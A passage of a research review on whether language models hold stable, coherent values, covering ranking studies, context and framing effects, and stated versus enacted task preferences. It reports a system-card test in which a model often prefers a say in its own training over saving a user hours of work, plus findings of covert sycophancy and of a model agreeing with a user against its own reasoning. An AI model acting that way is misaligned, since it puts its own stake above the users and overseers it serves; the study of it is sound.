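| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures near 5 are the least certain, because five was the maximum and the method became less accurate at five rankings in tests on simulated data.

To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral task and the half-lives. The single ranking again assumed equal noise, so the comparison doesn't show that a mixture would beat Mazeika and colleagues' more flexible formula. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared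 between items could look like several rankings.

They describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose members hold different values, but the extra rankings on the moral task could reflect either competing values or confusion, and the fit alone doesn't show which. DeepSeek-R1 14B showed confusion about a fact on the city task, where it placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight.

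Gemma 4 31B is an exception to the general finding, since one ranking accounted for its moral choices. It protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Its comparisons of jokes took about three rankings to account for, so whether one ranking is enough seems to depend on the subject as well as the model.

### Do models rank moral principles?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoids sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model before it produces any text. The paper tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all with reasoning off.

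The models compared violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A one-sentence story represented each violation. There were six groups of stories, from the most to the least severe, and each group appeared in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of 21 comparisons. The researchers applied three conditions to each set:

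- **One ranking:** there is a ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 in every comparison. In all, 60% of sets met this condition.
- **One decisive ranking:** the model follows the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 every time. Only 13% of sets met it.
- **A mixture of rankings:** some mixture of rankings reproduces the probabilities exactly. This was true of 22% of sets.

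GPT-5.2 did best, producing a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6. DeepSeek V3.2 produced a single ranking in 9 sets, but none of those rankings was decisive.

The 60% figure is far above chance, though the researchers emphasize the failures. If a model picked a winner at random in all 21 comparisons, the result would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹). The finding is also compatible with a low cycle rate. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any group makes the whole set fail, so if 1% of groups were cyclic, up to 35% of sets could fail.

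The condition for a mixture is strict in a different way. Any mixture must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

A model can follow one ranking almost perfectly and still break this rule. If it chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time and A over C 97% of the time, the total is 1.01. This may be why GPT-5.2 met the mixture condition in only 5 sets. The low figure of 22% is therefore weak evidence against the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues found. Those mixtures also allowed for random choices and only had to predict better than a single ranking.

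The effect of order is more damaging. The researchers compared the two orders of each group of stories, and the ranking or the violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. The stories were the same, so at least one of these rankings misrepresents whatever view the model has.

#### Rankings created by averaging

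When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Gemini's averaged answers fitted a mixture of rankings, even though its answers to each individual set did not.

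This problem may affect any study that fits one scale to pooled answers. Averaging over the two orders is sensible, but averaging over severity combines different stories. A model could reasonably judge a grave act of disloyalty worse than a minor physical harm. Even within a group, the human severity ratings differed by up to about a point on a five-point scale. A change in ranking between groups may therefore reflect differences between the stories rather than an unstable ranking of the principles.

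### Stronger and weaker versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers a library to a bus line, it should also prefer a better library to the same bus line. They note that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that predicting choices outside that set is a harder test.

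They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder from worst to best. The ladder for the library might run from a building that opens one morning a week to one that opens every evening. The models compared each step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair at temperature zero, with each order used half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome over one fixed alternative as the ladder outcome improved.

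A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of curves that passed, and the share with a statistically significant upward trend, for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
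| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

When these six models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 94% to 99% of the time. This makes badly written ladders a less likely explanation for the reversals, although some ladders were imperfect. GPT-5.5 audited 146 candidate ladders and clearly confirmed that every step changed only the intended property in just 9 of them. The researchers kept most of the inconclusive ones.

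Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are much less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues suggest, that coherence doesn't grow with scale, and that reasoning improves coherence. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models considerably more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

Flat curves also pass, and this flaw in the pass rate affects all three conclusions. A model that always chose the alternative, regardless of the ladder, would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with reasoning on, but its curves were unusually flat, and only 58.0% of them had an upward trend. Reasoning made upward trends less common in all six models, so some of the improvement in pass rates may come from flatter curves. A flat curve is sometimes correct, since no improvement to a library should make it preferable to ending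 a famine.

#### How many reversals could noise cause?

One stray answer can make a curve fail. Suppose a model prefers the ladder outcome at every step and gives that answer 99% of the time, with independent errors. It answers 140 questions per curve (20 at each of seven steps), so the chance that all 140 answers agree is 0.99¹⁴⁰, or 24%. A few curves with stray answers also pass because their errors fall at the bottom of the ladder. In total, about 31% of curves would pass, even though the model's preference never changes. If the model gave its usual answer 99.9% of the time, about 89% would pass.

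So an error rate below 1% could produce a pass rate as low as GPT-5.4's 41.3%. Such errors probably don't account for every reversal, because at temperature zero a model that strongly prefers one option should rarely give a stray answer, and errors should be concentrated in close comparisons. But hosted models do vary at this setting, and close comparisons are where a curve is likely to rise or fall. If the true probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 between two steps and the 20 answers at each step were independent, the measured rate would still fall about a fifth of the time.

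The paper describes a way to check this, by simulating each curve repeatedly to see how often noise would make it fall, but gives no results. It reports that the best-fitting curve without reversals accounts for 93% of the variation in the measured rates on average, which suggests that most reversals are small.

Models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 38% on ladders about personal freedom. Noise could explain this gap, because it causes more reversals on subjects where the comparisons are closer, though Ajayi and colleagues argue that it would affect every subject equally. The gap is also based on only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that models' preferences are almost perfectly coherent, but it doesn't yet show how incoherent they are.

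### Do the amounts agree?

A consistent ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Ford and colleagues tested models on these differences by asking what a person with a given description would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also gave the models two items with prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

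Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B. If A costs $350 and B costs $280, the traveller gains $50 from A and $20 from B. The model should then answer that B would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good a deal as A.

Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, and the researchers found the item values that best fitted the average answers. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices. For 48 pairs of offers, the last two columns show how often the two kinds of question produced significantly different amounts, and how often they led the model to clearly favour opposite offers.

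| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Amounts differed | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
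| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The two questions usually implied different amounts but seldom clearly reversed the choice. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant differences and by far the largest error on hotels, probably because its answers varied more, which made differences harder to establish.

Some disagreement may be reasonable. The calculation assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on its price, but a traveller could take a high room rate as a sign of quality, and only one of the two questions mentioned prices. The amount people say they would pay also changes with the wording of the question, and the study had no human comparison group.

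Amounts matter for the best-known claim in Mazeika and colleagues' paper, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived this exchange rate by fitting a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives saved, and finding the numbers at which two curves give equal utility. Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in utility can become large ratios. Suppose that saving twice as many lives raised utility by only 0.1 for either country. A ten-to-one exchange rate would then correspond to a gap in utility of 0.33. With a combined variance of 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 63% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. A weak preference between countries can thus produce an extreme exchange rate if the model responds too little to the number of lives at stake.

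## Whether preferences carry over between tasks and question formats

Mazeika and colleagues derived their exchange rates by asking models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with no surrounding task. In everyday use, a model usually makes such choices while doing a task, which is called the deployment context. If a resident asks for a news article about the city's plans or a script for an online video, the model may have to favour the bus line or the library as it writes. A preference that belongs to the model should mostly survive a change of deployment context, and it should appear whether the model rates the projects, chooses between them or writes about them freely.

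Early evidence on whether preferences carry over was mixed. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, assumed that a model must be consistent to have a value, and found the models they tested relatively consistent. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave models a standard psychological questionnaire about values after simulated conversations on different topics, and measured how closely each model's rankings of its values matched across topics. Some models' rankings changed more between topics than people's rankings had changed in studies that followed 20-year-olds for eight years and 10-year-olds for two. A change of topic is a much smaller disturbance than years of growing up, so the comparison should have favoured the models.

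A later paper, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), found evidence that values do carry over. It measured five broad values with two very different sets of prompts, one from psychology and one meant to provoke unsafe replies. The average correlation within a model between the two sets of scores was 0.87. But with only five values, the correlation can be that high just because a model scores far higher on social responsibility than on risk-taking both times.

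### Five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context directly and collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Each model had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task (the neutral version). The prompt included a line naming the task before the options and an instruction to reason within that task after them. The model could write up to 768 tokens before answering.

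In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. The difference was significant in 37% of these tests.

They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B to test the effect of smaller changes. Changing the temperature made a significant difference in 5% of tests, the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold. Rewording the instructions made a significant difference in 10% of tests, while changing the context did so in 37% for this model too. But the rewording was very light. For example, "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post". Fuller paraphrases flipped many verdicts in the FRAGILE benchmark, so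 the result doesn't show that context always matters more than wording.

The direction of the shifts is more convincing, because all five models moved toward the Global South in video scripts, and random variation would not move them all the same way. Seven of the countries belong to the richer Global North and eight to the Global South. On the subjective traits, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the northern countries an average of 2.7 places higher than the southern ones in the neutral version, but only 0.7 places higher when it wrote a video script. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North, which they treated as a built-in bias. But Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the Global South on the subjective traits.

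Some of the context effect must come from errors in recalling or comparing facts, rather than from preferences, because context also changes answers to factual questions. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without reasoning first, its choices about life expectancy differed significantly between nine of the ten pairs of contexts, compared with two of ten when it could reason.

### The same 50 outcomes in every context

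The second experiment used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a separate set of utilities for each context. It covered 50 outcomes in six groups: human lives in different regions, sums of money, animals, more power for AI systems, world events and the AI's own fate. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.96 across pairs of contexts, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair.

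These figures are compatible. For n outcomes, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places that an outcome moves. If all 50 outcomes moved four places, ρ would still be about 0.96. The actual average move was 2.5 places. The 60.8% figure also gives each outcome ten chances to differ, one for each pair of contexts, and a typical comparison found a significant change only 21.9% of the time. Some of those changes are side effects, because an outcome can drop a place when another one moves past it.

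The table shows the results by model. An exchange rate here is the utility of one outcome divided by the utility of another. The last column compares the rate's largest and smallest values across the five contexts.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Comparisons with a change | Average move (places) | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
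| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60.0% | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.0% | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |
| Average | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.5 | 2.47-fold |

Broad preferences carried over best. Rankings of world events, which ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed in only 7% of comparisons, while rankings of human lives changed in 24% and rankings of animals in 34%. Trhlik and colleagues attribute this to how much objective grounding a choice has. It could also reflect how far apart the options are in value to the model. The outcomes about human lives involved one death prevented or one year of life added in each of seven regions. A model may value these almost equally, which would make their order easy to change.

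Small shifts can still affect conclusions about safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who used only the school essay might have reported an alarming priority that the neutral version would not have revealed.

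#### What the exchange rates measure

The headline figure of 2.47 warrants more caution than the rankings because it compares the two most extreme of five contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was 1.55-fold. The researchers also ran their rewording and temperature controls only on the country rankings, so it is unclear how much the exchange rates would vary within a single context.

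Ratios also become large and unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The researchers gave the outcome "no change" a utility of zero in every context, so this problem affects any outcome that a model rates about the same as "no change". Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2.0 and outcome B falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The ratio doubles from 10 to 20, but if both outcomes have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses A over B 96.4% of the time before the change and 97.1% after it. If B fell from 1.0 to 0.9 instead, the ratio would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2.

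This problem probably explains the most extreme results, the 5% of pairs in the average model whose exchange rates varied more than 38-fold. It doesn't explain all the variation, because exchange rates for human lives still varied 1.84-fold at the median when the researchers always divided by the utility of receiving $1 million, and 1.93-fold when they used $100 million.

The experiment shows that the strength of these preferences depends on context, but it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the price a model puts on a life nearly doubles between contexts. That conclusion would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1.0 and $100 million has a utility of 1.5. A life with a utility of 1.5 is then worth $100 million, even though its utility is only one and a half times that of $1 million. The implied price could therefore vary much more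 than the ratio does, so no one should use 2.47 as a factor to adjust a number of lives or dollars.

### Is the model voicing someone else's preference?

A model that chooses differently in different writing tasks hasn't necessarily changed its preferences. When writing a Reddit post, for example, it may pick the option it expects a Reddit user to prefer. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because a task, unlike an assigned character, does not tell the model to be someone else. This reason is least convincing for the video script, which caused the shared shift toward the Global South, because the model writes the script in the first person for the user to speak.

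The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, and say their conclusion holds whatever the cause. That is true for predicting what the model will write, but it leaves open whether the model's own ranking changed.

There is some evidence that models adjust their answers to the people they associate with a prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* took 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and put them to Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts said the user was from a particular country, asked the model to play a character from that country, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. Naming a country often shifted the answers substantially, but not always toward what people in that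 country had said. So if a model does tailor its answers to the person it imagines wrote the prompt, that person may not resemble the real author.

The values a model expresses can vary with context even before it is trained as a chatbot. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found this in the version of Qwen2.5-32B trained only to predict text. The imagined-author explanation would predict this result, because such a model has learned to continue the writing of many different people. But the result comes from only one family of models, and it would also appear if the model had absorbed several conflicting sets of preferences.

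In the neutral version, which had no writing task, the models reasoned in a formal, heavily hedged style close to that of a school essay, and their rankings differed more from those in the Reddit post than from those in any other context. A question asked without a task is therefore also a context, and there is no special reason to treat the answer as the model's true preference.

Some shifts are also appropriate to the task. A news article should be more even-handed than a Reddit post, and a frightened user may need more warmth than a programmer. In an analysis of real conversations, Anthropic found that the values Claude expresses vary in four main ways, including from deference to caution and from warmth to rigor. A model can vary in these ways and still hold a stable view about which of two public projects is better.

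### Who is asking

Anthropic varied who appeared to be asking the questions in tests for its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. In one test, Anthropic offered the model a choice between having the company make a change the model had suggested for its own benefit, such as giving it a say in its training, and saving a user several hours of work.

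The model preferred the change to its own situation 59% of the time when the question stood alone. The rate rose to 83% when the prompt attributed the question to the company's model welfare team, and to 91% with a note that training might have led models to undervalue their own welfare. One passage in the card swaps the last two figures, but only the order given here fits the card's statement that three Claude models kept the same ranking under every version of the question.

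Within one version, the model's answers differed from its own majority answer only 8% of the time across 30 variations in wording and order. A researcher who tested only those variations would have concluded that the preference was firm and missed a shift of 24 points or more.

Part of the shift could be reasonable. The note about training gives the model a reason to correct for a bias, although the model can't check whether the bias exists. The team's name is closer to social pressure. It may suggest that the company is more likely to act on the answer, but it doesn't make a user's saved hours less valuable.

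The model's preference for avoiding harm was much stronger. When the alternative was refusing to write an insulting message, it chose the change to its own situation only 12% of the time, even with the welfare team named. The weaker preference also seems to have changed in the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5. According to the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare*, Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to put helping the user ahead of its own circumstances. When it did choose a change for its own benefit, it often justified the choice by saying it would also help the user.

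### Do larger models shift more?

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tried to change the value rankings of eight models from three families with six kinds of prompt: direct instructions, scoring rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and assigned characters. Larger models' rankings were much easier to change than smaller ones', and scenarios had the strongest effect.

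Several of these prompts tell the model what to do. Larger models follow instructions better, so a larger change in their rankings may reflect instruction-following rather than unstable preferences. The effect of scenarios is harder to explain this way, and it is consistent with the finding that changing the writing task can reorder a model's preferences.

The table of utilities above only weakly supports the idea that sensitivity grows with ability. Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest significant changes in rank, but its outcomes moved 2.7 places on average, slightly further than Claude Sonnet 4.6's and much further than Llama 3.3 70B's. A noisy model's outcomes can move a long way without producing a significant result, so Llama 3.1 8B may look stable mainly because its answers were harder to measure. The exchange rates fit the idea better, since they varied least for Llama 3.1 8B and most for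 Claude.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

A preference might also depend on how the model has to express it. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 model set-ups the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated each possible response alone, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answer without seeing the options. Fifteen set-ups used models without chatbot training, which often failed to follow the answer format.

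Ratings carried over to choices reasonably well. In the 17 set-ups with usable data, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 met all of the study's criteria, which included enough valid answers and a significant effect. The other seven still showed an effect in the same direction on all four sets of situations, so the pattern was not limited to the 10 that met the criteria.

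In individual cases, the model's preferences could still differ sharply between formats. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice. When it compared responses in pairs, it chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included that response. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Asking it to rate the city's two projects might similarly produce a different winner than asking it to choose between them.

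The researchers also used language models to identify which of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power, each response expressed, then ranked the values for each model and format. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Benevolence and conformity came first in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. Power came last in the choices and the free answers.

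The comparison between the free answers and the other two formats is uneven, so it doesn't show that models abandon their stated values when they write freely. The ratings and choices concerned the same written responses, so a mistake in labelling one response affected both rankings in the same way and could make the rankings look more alike. The free answers were new texts that needed their own labels. The main labelling method found no values in 47% of them, and people who labelled a sample agreed only moderately. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat these correlations as exploratory. The free answers may express somewhat different values, but poor labelling alone could account for much of the gap.

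#### Models prefer their own answers

The strongest link between formats was that models preferred answers they had already written. The researchers later had each model choose between its own free-form answer and the prepared responses. They scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared response both times and 0 if it switched. The median score across models was 0.79, so the typical model picked its own answer in both orders at least 79% of the time.

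This is a form of carry-over, but not necessarily of values. A model's own answer may be more detailed than a prepared one, or closer to its usual style. If it had written in favour of the library and then chose that text over a blunt sentence recommending the bus line, it might just prefer the better-developed text. A fairer test would use two texts matched for length and style that differ only in what they recommend.

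Option order affected the results in every set-up where the researchers could test for it. The effect was usually small, with a median shift of about two percentage points toward the first option, but it reached 16 points in one case.

### When the model may answer that it depends

The format also determines whether a model has to express a preference at all. *Mind the Gap* compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. The first came from asking which of two values the model preferred in the abstract. The second came from the actions it chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. The researchers ran the comparison in three ways:

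- When the model had to pick a side both times, the correlation between the rankings varied widely from model to model.
- When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions only, the correlation rose in most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
- When it could give those answers both times, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

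The rise makes sense because the researchers dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, which removed the comparisons on which the models had no firm view. The preferences that models expressed when they could answer neutrally predicted their choices in the dilemmas better than the preferences they were forced to express.

The fall may come mostly from a shortage of data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model gives a neutral answer to 90% of them, only 12 comparisons are left, which is too few to rank the values. The dilemmas had the same problem, because some versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers almost every time. A correlation near zero in these cases means that the models seldom committed to an action, not that they acted against their stated values.

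A model with a clear ranking of values should be able to follow it when reminded. The researchers put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and gave it the dilemmas again. The correlation between the ranking and the model's choices improved slightly in a few small models, but it fell in many others and fell consistently in the Claude models. The dilemmas may have raised considerations that a ranking of abstract values can't settle. A model that generally puts privacy above truthfulness might reasonably choose truthfulness when a lie would protect only a trivial secret.

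### Choosing a task and then doing it

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers, and an enacted preference is what it chooses when it has to carry out the choice. Models don't have to carry out the choices they make in the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*, although the paper calls these choices "revealed" preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* tested enacted preferences in 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose one of two tasks by naming it on the first line of its reply, and then had to do it.

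In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text to write was the same. The difference was larger in more capable models. It is hard to explain as a general preference for short answers, since that would have affected both kinds of job.

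In another paper, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Explaining a concept and solving a technical problem were popular, while ethical judgments and product recommendations were among the least popular for all 20 models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over one that matched it in every other measured respect. The paper calls this "covert sycophancy", but avoiding a question is different from siding with the person who asks it. In ordinary use, the model can't pick another question, so the finding doesn't show what the model would tell a resident whose favourite project is the worse one.

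#### From free writing to choices

The researchers also tested whether a preference carries over from one activity to another. They let each model write 20 essays on any topic, and 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative, with memory and attention as the most common topics. They then wrote questions that would lead to similar essays and mixed them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to every other kind.

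The tendency to write such essays therefore carried over to choices between questions. Question quality may explain part of the effect, because the paper also found that models prefer well-written questions, and many questions on Quora are not well written. The tendency did not carry over when the models could run programs and search the web. In that setting, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

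The models also agreed less with each other on practical work. The typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 across kinds of question but 0.5 to 0.6 across tasks from different industries. Most models ranked professional and technical services near the top and real estate near the bottom.

#### Stated and enacted preferences side by side

*AI Revealed Preferences* had no condition in which the models chose a task without doing it, so it can't show whether having to do the work changed their choices. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, made a more direct comparison for the Mythos Preview system card. The model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent with each other, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to perform. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them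 over concrete and simple ones.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own test in the same card. The company had Mythos Preview choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600, and complete the one it chose. The model's preference for a task rose with the task's difficulty more than in any earlier model tested. Eleos ran its own evaluations on two unfinished versions of the model, which might explain the difference. It will remain unclear whether the model acts on its preference for difficult work until someone runs both tests on the same tasks and the same version.

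The company's ranking of tasks stayed broadly similar when the researchers reworded the question casually, said that other agents would complete the leftover tasks, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. The new rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with the original. Asking which task would be most helpful gave a correlation of only 0.48. Someone can find one task more useful and still prefer another, so this lower correlation is not a failure of consistency.

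A test that only gives a model orders can also miss preferences that the model acts on when a task is optional. Eleos found that Mythos Preview would write in the style of relentlessly positive corporate announcements without protest when told to. When told that the user didn't mind whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones.

Value rankings are also unreliable predictors of behaviour in settings other than the Claude models' choices of task. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranked models' values using their replies to a large set of chat questions, and found that the rankings sometimes predicted behaviour on other questions, but not consistently.

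The dislike of harmful tasks carried over most widely. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ranked much the same tasks lowest, mainly requests for help with harassment, sabotage and hacking. The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* also tended to avoid questions with a high risk of harm, and avoided obscene ones even more strongly. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which may explain why this preference is so stable.

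## What would make a preference a value

Models' dislike of harmful tasks carries over well between tasks and question formats, while their preferences among countries or harmless tasks often shift. Whether any of these preferences counts as a value depends on what a value is, which is disputed even for people. On one account, a value is a stable disposition to choose in a certain way, and on another, it is a preference that someone endorses on reflection. Some psychologists argue that people often have no preference until someone asks for one.

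### A stable disposition to choose

A disposition is what something would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. In the same way, an official values public transport if they would favour it in a wide range of decisions, including ones that never come up.

A language model would meet this standard if its choices in some cases predicted its choices in others. Ajayi and colleagues connect this to trust, since it is hard to rely on someone whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict the next. Their results show that this predictability can be partial. In their experiment with better and worse versions of the same outcome, an outcome's quality helped in about 95% of cases to predict held-out choices, even though many of the models' preferences also contained reversals.

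*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that such dispositions might come from training, where a model learns what makes a continuation plausible or relevant. These learned standards act as values because they determine which ideas appear in a reply. According to the paper, a model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose turning living tissue into paperclips. That claim is too strong because plausibility depends on the prompt, and the same standards could favour that plan in a horror story.

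The dispositional account is easy to test because it requires only behavioural evidence, but it counts too many dispositions as values. Always picking the first option is a stable disposition, but nobody would call it a value. To count as a value, a disposition has to depend on what the options are like, such as how many people each one helps.

### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they care about which of their desires move them to act. He compared two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on. If both take the drug, only the first acts against a standard of his own.

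Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but his distinction suggests a stricter test for values. A model would need a standard for its own choices that affects what it does. Suppose a model's stated standard is that it shouldn't favour a project just because the user likes it. If it still does so after being shown its inconsistent answers side by side, it doesn't follow that standard.

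In its reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreeing with a user about traffic lights as a lie, but it then gave in and agreed in its reply. This resembles the unwilling addict's position. But a model's endorsement is also generated text, so the same framing and pressure that change its verdicts could change what it endorses.

People face a similar problem, since their desires about their desires can conflict. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt takes up this problem in his later articles, where what matters is whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with one side. For a model, being wholehearted would mean that its standards for its own choices agree with each other and don't depend on who is asking.

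The reflective account may demand too much. Someone can be honest all their life without ever thinking about honesty, and it would be odd to deny that they value it. A weaker version requires only that the person would endorse honesty if they thought about it. On this version, valuing is also a disposition, but to endorse rather than to choose.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), challenges the assumption that people have a ranking of all their options and simply report it. He quotes a joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks many preferences likewise don't exist until people are asked for them.

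The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips | Gain of 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips | Gain of 9 chips |

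People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. If a price measures how much someone wants a bet, these gamblers' choices and prices implied opposite preferences.

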